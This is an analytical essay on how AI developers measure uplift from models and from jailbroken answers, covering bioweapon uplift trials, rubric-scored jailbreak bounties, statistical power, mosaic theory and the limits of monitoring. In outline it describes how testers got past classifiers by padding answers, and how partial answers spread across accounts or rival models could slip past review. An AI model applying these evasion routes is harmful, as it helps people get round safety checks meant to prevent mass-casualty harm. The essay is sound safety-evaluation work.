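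Anthropic's results with newer models were stronger. In 2025 it gave contractors up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude without safeguards. Anthropic reported that participants with Claude Opus 4 scored on average 2.53 times as high as the control group. Their plans also had substantially fewer critical failures, mistakes serious enough to ruin a plan on their own. These results contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 with stronger protections.

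A score 2.53 times as high doesn't mean that a plan is 2.53 times as likely to work, because the ratio depends on how the rubric awards points and on how well the control group does. If the highest possible score is 100 per cent and the control group averages 40, the ratio can't exceed 2.5, however good the model is. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven AI companies, reports that each group had only eight to ten people and that the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. It lists no trial for the other six companies, including OpenAI, whose earlier study was by then about a year and a half old.

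In April 2026, Anthropic reported a harder test with Claude Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5. Biologists with doctorates had 16 hours over three days to write a complete protocol for recovering a difficult but already published virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Twelve people with a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for ten people with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic says the Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than the six-person control group.

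In an earlier trial, participants using the still older Claude Opus 4.5 did better than those using Opus 4.6, averaging 5.6 critical failures. That may be because they could spread their 16 hours over four days, or it may be luck, since each group had ten people. Small changes between models therefore shouldn't be read as a trend.

Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable. Nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best one still had two critical failures. This is weaker support than it seems for the idea that incomplete help is useless. One critical failure is enough to make a protocol fail, but these failures are in a written draft, and a reader who recognises them can correct them. As with the missing lines in the bread recipe, the number of mistakes doesn't show how easy they are to spot. Anthropic adds that someone with a perfect protocol would still be far from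 succeeding in the laboratory, because the work is hard even for experts.

Anthropic also had the model write five protocols alone, using additional software tools. These protocols averaged 4.0 critical failures, so a biologist with a doctorate and 16 hours for the task seems to have added little to what the model could do by itself.

In a second trial of the same model, ten biologists with doctorates used it to plan a catastrophic biological event. The outside graders judged that no plan was both highly improved by the model and likely to succeed. In several cases, the model had elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without flagging its problems.

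### Teams with an AI specialist

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 describes the June 2026 trials, which used five teams of three, each with a biologist, someone with operational expertise and an experienced user of AI models. Including the experienced user addressed one of the main weaknesses of earlier trials, that participants didn't know how to get good answers. The teams reported moderate to high uplift for most parts of their plans for a catastrophic biological event, though less for obtaining and producing the agent. Graders who tested the plans still found critical gaps in every one. The trials had no control group, so they can show how good the plans were but not how much of that was due to the model.

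In a companion trial on new chemical agents, seven chemists with doctorates used the model, while a control group of just three had only the internet. Anthropic reports significant uplift over the control group, but says the plans, though plausible on paper, still faced problems of physics and scale that the model couldn't solve.

In a defensive exercise, six biologists, each paired with an AI specialist, had 16 hours to design a way of protecting rice from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the three non-specialist teams outscored all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage in knowledge. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

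Six teams are too few to establish that, since one or two unusually good or bad days could hide a real advantage. The time saved is also the graders' estimate, not a measured comparison. But the exercise tested something the February studies didn't. Hong and colleagues asked whether a beginner could do basic laboratory work. Here, trained people worked outside their own field with a much newer model and expert help in using it. A developer who cites the laboratory trial to show that leaks are harmless has evidence about the first situation but needs a separate argument about the second.

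### Do plans overstate uplift, or do laboratories understate it?

One side of the dispute argues that written trials measure the wrong thing, because laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge that text cannot supply, such as how to recognise healthy cells by eye or keep a sample free of contamination. Hong and colleagues found some evidence for this. Very few participants finished the core tasks, with or without access to AI models, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, participants with models came to think the models helped them less, while those without became more confident that models would have helped.

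But the pattern across tasks doesn't fit this explanation very well. Growing cells was supposed to be hard because it depends on tacit skill, yet more than half of the people with only the internet managed it. Anthropic's eight-person pilot had suggested the same thing. By contrast, more than four in five people in each group failed to assemble DNA, and on that task the models plainly lacked knowledge, because they got sequences and materials wrong. If wrong answers caused much of the failure, better models could prevent it without anyone becoming more skilful with their hands.

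The opposing view is mainly that laboratory trials understate uplift because they test old models on people who have barely learned to use them. Righetti counted four launches of leading models while the trial was running. By the time the results came out, the models it tested were at least eight months old, and Anthropic has since released several generations. Hong and colleagues themselves warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case. They point to specialised biology systems that make fewer errors with sequences, and to tools that could make models easier for beginners to use.

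The argument about practice is weaker than the argument about old models. Within the trial, neither people who used the models more nor people who uploaded more images were significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check. This isn't decisive, because people who are struggling may ask more questions, which would hide a benefit. Still, it means that longer training in using AI might not have changed much, at least for that task.

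Both biases can be present at once. Even a written protocol with no mistakes would overstate what a beginner could do with it, and a laboratory trial with 2025 models would understate what a 2026 model could add. On present evidence, the second bias seems more serious for a developer arguing that leaks don't matter. The gap between having a plan and carrying it out in the laboratory probably closes slowly, while models have improved quickly on the sort of question that held the beginners back. The laboratory trial supports the claim fairly well for beginners using mid-2025 models, but gives it little support for specialists or current models, because the trial included neither.

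A new laboratory trial would help more than further argument. The first trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, which Righetti describes as comparable to the cost of leading biology benchmarks. He thinks the main obstacle is finding people who can run such trials, since adding another model to an existing trial is fairly simple. He proposes running trials about twice a year, with quicker tests for each model released in between. He also proposes starting now to design trials for expert teams, who are harder to recruit and whose success is harder to define.

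His schedule assumes that a company can tighten its safeguards if a later trial finds more uplift than expected. The company can do that for a model that runs on its own servers, but if it has let people download the model, it can't recall those copies when a trial finishes six months later.

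## How is the usefulness of leaked answers measured?

Uplift trials are slow and expensive, so developers usually judge a leak by grading the leaked answer. But Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, point out that human graders need a lot of expertise to tell a good weapon design from a bad one, and that a model used as the grader may lack it. A grader who sees only the leaked answer also can't know how much better the model would have done without its safeguards.

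Anthropic scores leaked answers against a rubric built from a helpful-only model's answers. The rubric lists the details that recur in those answers, and a grader counts how many of them the leaked answer contains.

### Making the checklist

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) took five answers to each test question from a helpful-only model. A language model then listed the key details in each answer, grouped by topic, and merged the five lists into one checklist of the details they had in common. A typical answer covered 8 to 18 topics. They told the language model to leave out words from the question and, in most cases, general knowledge and safety advice, so that an answer couldn't earn points with them. Each topic is worth one point, and any of several acceptable phrases earns it.

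For the bug bounty that tested their classifiers, Sharma and colleagues counted an answer as a successful leak if it scored at least half as much as the average answer from the unguarded, helpful-only model. That threshold is about a third of the merged checklist, because a single helpful-only answer usually covers only about two-thirds of it. On a checklist of 12 topics, helpful-only answers would average about eight points, and a leaked answer would pass with four.

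Later evaluations have kept using the 50 per cent cut-off. In its May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic tested its new classifiers on attacks from an earlier bounty that had drawn out at least half the detail of an unguarded answer. The classifiers blocked 98.3 per cent of them. That figure doesn't cover attacks that had drawn out less, such as 40 per cent of the detail, because the test excluded them. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) kept the same cut-off for single answers and called an attack "high-risk" if it met the cut-off on more than five of eight questions.

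Sharma and colleagues introduced the cut-off as a rule for paying testers and didn't base it on evidence about what people can do with a partial answer. Moving it changes the results a good deal. With the cut-off at 50 per cent, nine of the 113 reports in their bounty met it on more than six of the ten questions. When they required about as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report met it on more than five.

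The cut-off also depends on the model. If a newer model gives fuller answers, the checklist grows and the cut-off rises. A leaked answer that would have counted as harmful last year could then fall below the cut-off this year, even though it is just as useful to the reader.

### What a count of details misses

Each detail on the checklist earns one point, whether or not the work depends on it. Suppose a checklist has ten details, three of them essential, and a leaked answer contains five of the ten at random. It will include all three essential details only about one time in twelve, so half an answer would nearly always be useless. But real leaked answers don't omit details at random, and a reader may be able to fill the gaps, as with the bread recipe.

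Building the checklist from recurring details creates a bias. A model is likely to repeat what many sources agree on, which is also what people can most easily find without it. A detail that appears in only one of the five answers may be left off the checklist, even if an attacker would struggle to find it anywhere else. But a mistake that the model makes every time becomes an item that earns a point. The grader awards points for matches, so adding false statements to an answer doesn't lower its score.

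Scores can also make a leak look more useful than it is. Sharma and colleagues found that some of the most successful testers got their points by eliciting long answers full of tangential technical material that happened to match the checklist. They believe many high-scoring answers were substantially less helpful than what the unguarded model would have written. They also admit their rubrics did not reliably distinguish harmless knowledge from information someone could act on, which could make scores too high or too low.

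Anthropic's draft scale for rating cyberattack jailbreaks compares the output with existing tools and gives a lower rating if an expert has to sort the good outputs from the bad. This comes closer to measuring usefulness than the rubric's count of details does, but it relies on judgement.

Sharma and colleagues tried to connect their scores to real-world harm with a simple model that they call illustrative. In the model, an attacker has to complete every step of a process, with a 95 per cent chance of completing a step given a full answer and 50 per cent given half the detail. Based on their best tester's results, they assumed that the attacker would get a full answer for 60 per cent of the steps and half the detail for the rest. Over 50 steps, the safeguards would then make success about 100,000 times less likely than with an unguarded model.

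Nearly all of that reduction comes from the assumption that half the detail gives a 50 per cent chance. If the reader could fill most of the gaps, raising the chance to 85 per cent, the same calculation would give only about a ninefold reduction. Sharma and colleagues note that real people can recover from some errors by asking further questions. A rubric score can't be used to determine which percentage is closer to the truth.

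### A week of public attacks

The best-known results from rubric scoring come from a public challenge in February 2025. Anthropic put a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet online for a week and invited anyone to try to extract answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Participants used an automated grader to see whether each answer had passed. According to Anthropic's May 2025 report, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question, and four of them extracted answers to all eight. Anthropic estimated that those four needed at least 33 hours each, and about 50 on average.

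The later questions stayed hard even for people who had already found an approach that worked. Everyone who had seven answers needed at least three more hours of active effort to get the eighth. On the sixth question, testers went through at least 40 rounds of feedback from the grader.

These figures are good evidence that the classifiers slowed attackers considerably, but weaker evidence about how many people could eventually succeed. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web page about the research, puts the total effort at roughly 3,700 hours. If the four finishers account for about 200 of those, the other 335 people spent about ten hours each on average. Most gave up or ran out of time long before the point at which the four finishers succeeded. The first prizes were also not announced until the third day.

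<br>

Anthropic judged that only one of the four had found a universal jailbreak and that a second was borderline. The other two had answers to all eight questions but didn't meet the contest's definition. That distinction may not matter much to someone who only wants the answers. Simon Willison, who writes a widely read blog on software and AI, had already objected to the earlier bounty's goal on similar grounds. He thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. The "high-risk" category that Cunningham and colleagues later adopted partly addresses this objection. They counted 13 high-risk attacks on an older classifier system, of which only four could get every question answered in half the detail the unguarded model gives.

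Testers had an important advantage over real attackers because the grader showed them within moments whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to find out by trying to follow it. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have updated them. The grader refused to mark about 1 per cent of submissions, and 10 per cent on one question, but Anthropic calculated that fixing this would have changed the outcome of only 0.26 per cent of them.

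Other differences make the results a poor guide to the product that Anthropic released. The classifiers it later put into service were smaller than the ones it tested and tuned to block fewer harmless requests, so Anthropic warned that the released system might be less robust. A different set of eight questions could also have produced a very different number of finishers, because in Sharma and colleagues' bounty only four reports passed on the hardest question and more than 30 on the easiest.

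### Scores that stop at the pass mark

Anthropic also used the challenge as evidence that leaked answers are worse than unguarded ones. The table shows Anthropic's average scores for the leaked answers that passed and for the helpful-only model's answers. The last column is the first score as a percentage of the second.

| Question | Leaked answers that passed | Pass mark | Helpful-only answers | Leaked as share of helpful-only |
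|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | 4 | 6.8 | 62% |
| 2 | 4.8 | 4 | 4.4 | 109% |
| 3 | 3.2 | 3 | 4.6 | 70% |
| 4 | 6.2 | 6 | 8.25 | 75% |
| 5 | 5.1 | 5 | 8.6 | 59% |
| 6 | 6.0 | 4 | 9.6 | 63% |
| 7 | 4.2 | 4 | 6.5 | 65% |
| 8 | 5.0 | 5 | 7.2 | 69% |

On seven of the eight questions, the leaked answers scored lower, usually by about a third. But testers moved on to the next question as soon as they passed and had no reason to improve a passing answer, so the scores don't show how good the leaked answers could have been. On six questions, the average leaked answer scored within 0.2 points of the pass mark. On the eighth, the average was exactly the pass mark, so practically every passing answer must have earned exactly five points.

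Anthropic acknowledges that much of the gap is probably explained by testers stopping early. It still concludes that many jailbreaks reduce a model's abilities. That may well be right, but the table can't establish it, because a higher pass mark would have required testers to keep going, and nobody knows how far they would have got.

The second question is the exception, with leaked answers averaging 4.8 points and helpful-only answers 4.4. The jailbreaks probably didn't improve the model. The leaked average leaves out every answer that failed, while the helpful-only average includes weak answers. The pass mark was also unusually high compared with the helpful-only score, so any answer that passed had to score close to the helpful-only average. Padding could have added a few points too. Still, by the only measure Anthropic used, the leaked answers to that question were no worse than the helpful-only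 ones.

A fairer comparison would take each successful jailbreak, run it many times on every question and grade all the results, including the failures. It would also reward testers for detail beyond the pass mark. Anthropic's continuing bounty programme partly does this by paying more, up to $26,000, for jailbreaks that preserve more of the model's quality.

### Giving people the jailbreak

A more direct test of whether leaked answers are useful is to give them to people and see what they can do with them. Anthropic reported a small trial of this kind in an appendix to the same report.

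The participants were 24 novices with backgrounds in science or engineering but no experience in biology. They had up to 16 hours to write a detailed plan for acquiring an infectious virus. Anthropic divided them into three groups of eight:

- The first group had only internet search.
- The second also had a helpful-only model.
- The third had a guarded model and a tool that applied a jailbreak for them, which an expert tester had developed.

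People with extensive experience in biosecurity graded the plans against a rubric written in advance.

The group with the helpful-only model scored significantly higher than both other groups. The jailbreak group did about as well as the internet group, with no statistically significant difference. Anthropic concluded that this particular jailbreak had made the model's help much worse.

This design avoids several of the problems with marking single answers. Participants worked for days before graders marked what they had produced, so someone who got a vague answer could ask again, combine it with a web page or drop it. The helpful-only group also served as a check on the test, because if all three groups had scored the same, the task might have been one on which no model could help.

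However, participants in the trial had trouble getting access to the models and the jailbreak tool at first, so Anthropic gave the jailbreak group three days, while the others had two. The lost time would have lowered that group's scores and the extra day would have raised them, and it is impossible to tell which effect was larger. Anthropic confirmed that the tool produced relevant answers, and its staff helped anyone who reported errors.

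The result also covers only one jailbreak, which the participants hadn't made and may not have known how to adapt. Anthropic warns readers not to assume that other jailbreaks reduce the quality of answers as much. Other research supports this warning. Nikolić and colleagues found that the loss of quality varies widely between jailbreaks. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same and advises developers not to rely on that loss in safety cases.

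### Why "no significant difference" is not "no difference"

In the trial, the helpful-only group clearly beat the jailbreak group, which is direct evidence that the jailbreak gave people less than full help. The claim that leaked answers are useless also requires that the jailbreak gave people little or nothing beyond what the internet gave them. The evidence for that is much weaker, because it is only the absence of a significant difference between two groups of eight.

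When a small uplift trial finds no significant difference, it may only mean that the trial was too small to detect a real one. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, and almost all of them based the claim only on a non-significant test.

How large a difference a trial can detect depends mainly on the number of people in it. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, a guide for researchers who test teaching methods, gives the standard formula for comparing the averages of two groups. With the usual 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power, it reduces to

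n ≈ 16/d²

where n is the number of people in each group and d is the true gap between the averages, measured in standard deviations. (A standard deviation is a measure of how widely individual scores are spread.) Power of 80 per cent means that if the gap is real, four trials out of five will find it significant. The 16 is a rounded value of 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², in which 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power.

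Setting n to 8 gives d² = 2, so d is about 1.4. An exact calculation, which the guide recommends for groups this small, gives about 1.5. A gap that large would put the average person in the jailbreak group ahead of more than nine in ten people in the internet group.

Suppose graders marked the plans out of 100 and scores within each group had a standard deviation of 20 points. The trial could then reliably detect only a benefit of about 28 to 30 points or more. If the jailbreak added 10 points, the trial would miss it about 85 per cent of the time. If full help added 40 points, a jailbreak that preserved a quarter of that benefit would most likely produce the result Anthropic reported, with the helpful-only group well ahead and no significant difference between the other two.

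Even if the jailbreak and internet groups had averaged exactly the same score, the 90 per cent confidence interval for the true difference would have extended about 18 points in either direction, so the result would not have ruled out a sizeable difference.

### What would count as evidence of no useful help

Researchers who want to show that an effect is too small to matter can use an equivalence test. In an ordinary test, researchers assume there is no difference and look for evidence against that assumption, while in an equivalence test they assume there is a difference large enough to matter and need evidence to rule it out. A small, noisy study therefore fails to show equivalence, whereas the same noise in an ordinary test helps anyone hoping for a null result.

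Before seeing the data, researchers choose a margin, the smallest difference that would matter. In the usual version, they then run two one-sided tests, one to rule out a difference above the upper margin and one to rule out a difference below the lower margin. They can claim equivalence only if both tests reject, which in practice means that the whole 90 per cent confidence interval lies inside the margins. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, give the example of generic drugs. A generic counts as equivalent to the original if the 90 per cent interval for the ratio between them, on a standard measure of how the body handles the drug, falls between 0.80 and 1.25.

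A developer studying a leak needs to test only the upper margin, because the concern is whether a jailbreak improves people's plans. This one-sided test, which Lakens also describes, needs fewer people than the two-sided test, but still far more than eight. The table assumes 80 per cent power, a 5 per cent error rate and a jailbreak with no true effect. The two-sided figures come from Lakens, and the one-sided figures use the same approximation.

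| Largest benefit the developer is willing to ignore | People per group, two-sided test | People per group, one-sided test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 standard deviations | 28 | about 20 |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 70 | about 50 |
| 0.3 standard deviations | 191 | about 140 |

A study needs many more participants if the jailbreak provides a small benefit that is still below the margin. With scores that vary by 20 points and a margin of 10, a developer would need about 50 people per group if the true benefit were zero, but about 200 if it were five points.

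Choosing the margin is the hardest part. Tomek and colleagues say that researchers will reasonably disagree about it, so they should state their choice prominently and justify it. Lakens suggests that psychologists with no theoretical or practical reason to prefer a particular margin should use the smallest effect their sample can reliably detect. That is a sensible way to get a field started, but it would be a bad rule for safety, because a developer could dismiss a larger benefit by recruiting fewer people. For a leak, the margin is the same as the usefulness threshold, so it needs the same justification.

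Anthropic's account of its trial gives no such margin, and the appendix describes the results as preliminary. A one-sided test with a margin of half a standard deviation would need about 150 people across the same three groups. That is nearly as many as Hong and colleagues recruited for their laboratory trial, but each person would take part for a few days instead of eight weeks. The developer would then have a defensible answer for novices using one jailbreak on one model, but would still have to decide how many other jailbreaks to test the same way.

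## Do partial answers add up across sessions?

Nearly all the scores in the previous section are for single answers, but people can keep answers and combine them. Over a few weeks, someone might question one model from two accounts, question a competitor's model, and read published papers. The combined material could exceed a developer's usefulness threshold even if every answer fell below it.

A limit on each answer doesn't limit how much several answers give together. If two copies of the bread recipe each contain four of the ten details, a grader gives both 40 per cent, and both fail a 50 per cent cut-off. The marks are the same whether the copies contain the same four details or eight between them.

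Export officials faced a version of this problem when buyers linked permitted computers into more powerful clusters. But lawyers who deal with state secrets and statisticians who protect personal data have studied it most closely.

### Secrets made of harmless parts

The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which sets rules for classifying US national security information, allows officials to classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if together they reveal "an additional association or relationship" (section 1.7(e)). That relationship must meet the order's ordinary standards for classification, and the separate items must not already reveal it.

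Those standards restrict the rule. An official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would cause, and must leave the information unclassified if there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy. The order also covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so officials cannot classify the pieces already in a library. Similarly, an AI developer can withhold its own model's answers but not a rival's.

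Officials can sometimes avoid the problem by classifying the few items that would reveal the secret to someone who has the rest. That works only if they can tell in advance which items those are.

Courts use a looser version of the idea, which lawyers call the mosaic theory. In *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, considered a lawsuit by 27 people and organisations that had opposed the Vietnam War. They alleged that the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications, had intercepted their international messages, and wanted it to admit or deny this. They argued that a yes or no, without the contents of any message, would not show which communication circuits the agency monitored.

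The judges called this naive. A foreign organisation that had written to several of the plaintiffs would know which circuits had carried the messages. If it also learned whether the NSA had acquired each plaintiff's messages, it could get a good idea of which circuits the agency was watching. The court compared intelligence work to "the construction of a mosaic" and accepted the government's claim of secrecy, even for a programme on which the trial judge had rejected it.

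The U.S. Supreme Court's *CIA v. Sims* (1985) concerned MKULTRA, a secret Cold War programme of research into brainwashing and interrogation. The plaintiffs had asked for the names of the researchers and their institutions under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. The Court held that the CIA could withhold both, because someone who already knew about the project could often identify the researcher from the institution. The CIA had already named the institutions that didn't object, but the Court held that this didn't oblige it to name the others.

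The name of a university would mean nothing to most readers, but the Court was concerned about foreign intelligence services, which can gather everything public and have "substantial expertise" in drawing conclusions from small details. The danger of such a detail, like that of a leaked answer, depends on who has it.

Courts still reason this way. According to the Justice Department's case summary *ACLU v. CIA* (2022), a federal appeals court compared minor details of intelligence work to pieces of a jigsaw puzzle. The court found no basis for a trial judge's view that the information was too old to remain classified.

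### The trouble with mosaic arguments

David Pozen (2005), in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act*, accepts that the theory is "essentially valid" but objects to how federal agencies have applied it, especially after the September 2001 attacks. He finds their uses "unfalsifiable", at odds with the purpose of FOIA and open to "abuse and overbreadth". Almost any document could be the missing piece of some picture, so an agency that doesn't have to describe the picture can justify withholding almost anything. The government can also use this reasoning against private writers, as in United States v. Progressive, where it tried to stop a magazine article.

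Judges have made mosaic claims easier to win. In Halkin, the court gave "utmost deference" to the government and required only a reasonable danger of exposure. In Sims, the Supreme Court added that even explaining why something must stay secret might give information away. That is partly true, but it leaves the other side with no explanation to test. Pozen wants judges to examine mosaic claims more closely.

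In *The Mosaic Theory*, Jaffer (2010) distinguishes the undisputed fact that insignificant information can become significant in combination from the arguments people usually base on it. The general fact doesn't establish, for example, that a particular document should be kept secret.

A critic of an AI model can claim that any harmless answer is part of a dangerous whole, and the developer can always reply that the answer is harmless on its own. The mosaic claim in Halkin is more convincing than most because the judges explained who would combine the pieces and what they would learn. A critic of an AI model may be unable to explain this in public without spreading the information, but could explain it privately to the developer or a government evaluator.

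### How privacy researchers count small disclosures

Statisticians who publish data about people have gone further and worked out mathematically how disclosures add up. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, gives the example of an employer that pays for its staff's healthcare and sees how many employees are receiving prenatal care. The count covers the whole workforce, but if it goes up on the day a new employee starts, the employer has a strong hint that she is pregnant.

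Differential privacy limits such hints by adding random noise to each published figure. The limit is set by a number, ε (epsilon). If two databases differ in only one person's record, the probability of getting any given figure from one is at most e^ε times the probability of getting it from the other, where e is about 2.718. Seeing the figure can therefore change a reader's odds on any guess about that person's record by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1.

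The rule for totals is called basic composition. If a publisher releases k figures, each with independent noise and a limit of ε, then

total ε ≤ kε

The probabilities of independent events multiply, and multiplying k factors of e^ε gives e^(kε). Twenty figures with an ε of 0.1 each therefore have a total ε of at most 2, so together they can change the odds by a factor of up to about 7.4.

Say the employer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a particular employee has some illness. One such figure can raise this to at most 10.9 per cent, but twenty can raise it to about 45 per cent. Anyone who checked the figures one at a time would find that each revealed little.

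This is a worst case. Steinke shows that the general limit can't be lower, but in his example the figures reach it only if all the random errors fall on the same side. With twenty figures, that happens about once in a million. A publisher can prove a tighter limit by accepting a tiny chance that it will be exceeded.

Publishers also use the rule as a budget. To keep the total for twenty figures at 0.1, a publisher has to hold each to 0.005, which takes twenty times as much noise. How much one figure may safely reveal depends on how many others the publisher will release.

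### From totals back to individuals

An attacker can recover nearly all the secrets in a database from inexact answers if the errors are small enough. *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy* (Dinur and Nissim, 2003) studies a database that holds one secret yes or no about each person. An attacker can ask how many people in a chosen group have a yes, but each reply is only approximate. If the attacker asks about every possible group, and every reply is off by less than 5 per cent of the total number of people, any list of secrets that fits all the replies will be right for at least 80 per cent of the people.

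*The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains why. If a list is wrong about more than 20 per cent of people, it must be wrong in the same direction about more than 10 per cent, for example by recording no when the truth is yes. One of the attacker's questions was about exactly that group. The true count for the group and the count on the list differ by more than 10 per cent of the database, so they can't both be within 5 per cent of the reply, and the attacker would already have rejected the list.

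Asking about every group is impractical, since even 30 people form more than a billion groups. But Dinur and Nissim also found a method in which the number of questions grows only in proportion to the number of people. It needs more accurate replies, with errors much smaller than the square root of the number of people. For a database of 10,000 people, the errors must be well below 100.

An attacker who can't rebuild a database may still do harm. Cohen and colleagues describe a publisher that bases all its figures on a random half of the people in its database. Nobody could then recover three-quarters of the secrets, because the figures leave out half the people, but those included may have no protection. Similarly, a test in which nobody assembles a complete answer can miss the harm a large part of one might do.

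In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) carried out a national-scale reconstruction. Most of them were current or former staff of the US Census Bureau, which had published more than 150 billion statistics from its 2010 count. The Bureau had treated individual records as risky, so it released only a 10 per cent sample and identified locations only by areas of at least 100,000 people. It considered tables of totals safer and published them for single census blocks, some of which had only one resident.

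The team used 34 of the 180 sets of tables to reconstruct a list of individuals, with each person's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. In 70 per cent of blocks, home to 97 million people, an attacker could confirm from published data alone that every record matched the confidential file behind the tables. The team also tested whether an attacker could link the records to particular people. In the perfectly reconstructed blocks, an attacker could infer race and ethnicity with 95 per cent accuracy for the 3.4 million people who differed in either from the most common combination on their block. The Bureau adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census.

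Some statisticians dispute how much such reconstructions expose. *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* (Muralidhar, 2022), a response to an earlier account of the work, points out that many different lists fit the same tables. Muralidhar counted 308,880 ways to assign exact ages to 13 men in one part of Wyoming. He then made ten lists for 338 men in their late twenties and matched each list to a hypothetical file of names, and no record got the same name on all ten.

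Muralidhar's lists differ only in exact ages, and he accepts that most of the other details are easy to rebuild, so the disagreement is narrower than it looks. The figure of 97 million from Abowd and colleagues is based on 38 age bands rather than exact ages, so much of his objection doesn't apply to it. His objection is stronger against claims to have named particular people, because an attacker with ten equally good lists can't be sure which name is right.

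### Why AI developers can't borrow the formula

The privacy results depend on a unit of measurement, and there is no agreed unit for dangerous know-how. They also depend on a fixed database. The Census Bureau had a complete list of its published tables, and its staff could check a reconstruction against the confidential records. An AI developer has no list of everything a person has read or asked elsewhere, and no master file to compare the result with.

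Even adding up partial answers may be the wrong way to measure their combined usefulness. Publishers can add up differential privacy limits across releases because each guarantee holds whatever else the reader knows. But the value of a piece of know-how depends heavily on what else the reader has. Nine details may be useless without a tenth, and a tenth that repeats the first adds nothing. Knowing how to do something also doesn't guarantee doing it well. Someone who can recite a whole recipe may still bake badly, whereas working out a neighbour's census answers is already a breach of privacy.

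The privacy research shows that we can't infer that a set of answers is safe just because each answer is. A developer who claims the set is safe has to support that claim in some other way.

### Skill, mistakes and attention

Published research on AI models finds that a person can get more by combining a model's separate answers than from any one of them. A developer can reply that combining answers takes skill, that errors accumulate, and that asking many questions is more likely to attract attention.

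The point about skill is a good one for novices. Combining partial answers requires noticing what is missing and deciding which of two conflicting answers to believe, and novices are often bad at this. Participants in Zhang and colleagues' study could check one model against another and still got most questions wrong.

The argument that combining partial answers takes skill is weak when applied to specialists, who need fewer pieces and already know how they fit together. Models may also supply some of that skill, as they seem to have done for the non-specialist teams in Anthropic's rice exercise.

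Errors can accumulate. If a project needs twenty correct answers and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of containing a serious mistake, all twenty will be right only about 12 per cent of the time. This fits Anthropic's assumption that a novice who relied on degraded answers for weeks would struggle. But the figure depends heavily on how many mistakes the person catches. If checking reduces the chance of a serious mistake to 2 per cent per answer, all twenty will be right about 67 per cent of the time.

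Asking more questions doesn't always help a reader check the answers. Dinur and Nissim's attacker could succeed despite inaccurate replies because the errors had a known maximum size and the questions overlapped. A language model's mistakes have no such limit, and the model may repeat the same mistake every time. Asking again would then make the reader more confident in a wrong answer.

Anthropic's trial with 24 novices comes closest to testing whether partial answers add up, because graders marked only the finished plans. The jailbroken model's answers don't seem to have improved those plans much, though the trial was too small to rule out a sizeable benefit. It also lasted only a few days, so it is weak evidence about what someone could collect over months or from several companies.

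Suppose each question has an independent 2 per cent chance of prompting a review. Five questions would have about a 10 per cent chance of prompting at least one review, and fifty would have about a 64 per cent chance. The chance of detection therefore grows with the size of the project, which is an advantage over judging each answer on its own.

However, real questions aren't independent. If a question looks like ordinary coursework, the hundredth one like it may seem no more suspicious than the first. Reviewers who investigated everyone who asked such questions would mostly find students. To tell a dangerous project from a degree course, they need to see a good part of what one person has asked before that person has finished.

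### What a company can see

In its June 2026 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic described its approach to monitoring Claude Fable 5. It conceded that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, which can draw out some information about cyberattacks in specific circumstances. It aimed to keep jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to produce, and use monitoring to detect and shut down successful attacks quickly. It also required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable so it could study and respond to jailbreaks, and said this had "real costs" with customers.

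Reviewers can't connect questions whose records the company has deleted. A 30-day retention period is short if a novice needs dozens of answers over weeks or months, as Anthropic expects. On the last day of a 90-day project, a reviewer could read only the final third of the conversations. The company could keep suspicious conversations for longer, but if nothing looked suspicious until day 90, the records from the first two months would already be gone.

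A developer that tolerates narrow jailbreaks also needs to address their combined effect. Ten of them might each expose a different part of a subject, or they might all expose the same part. Anthropic reported that thousands of hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak for Fable 5. This is good evidence that no single method the testers tried exposed everything, but it doesn't show how much the narrow ones would expose together.

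Monitoring has caught some long projects. Anthropic found the researcher working on bird flu viruses, but only after several weeks of work. The research platform behind the chikungunya request was a harder case, because it had many users and its operators soon returned after a ban. In such cases, a reviewer could mistake several people's questions for one project, or miss that one person was using several accounts.

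Because that platform could also use a competitor's model, neither company would have a full record of what the users received. If someone downloads a model and runs it on their own computer, its developer may have no record of the questions. AI companies also can't see which published papers a person has read.

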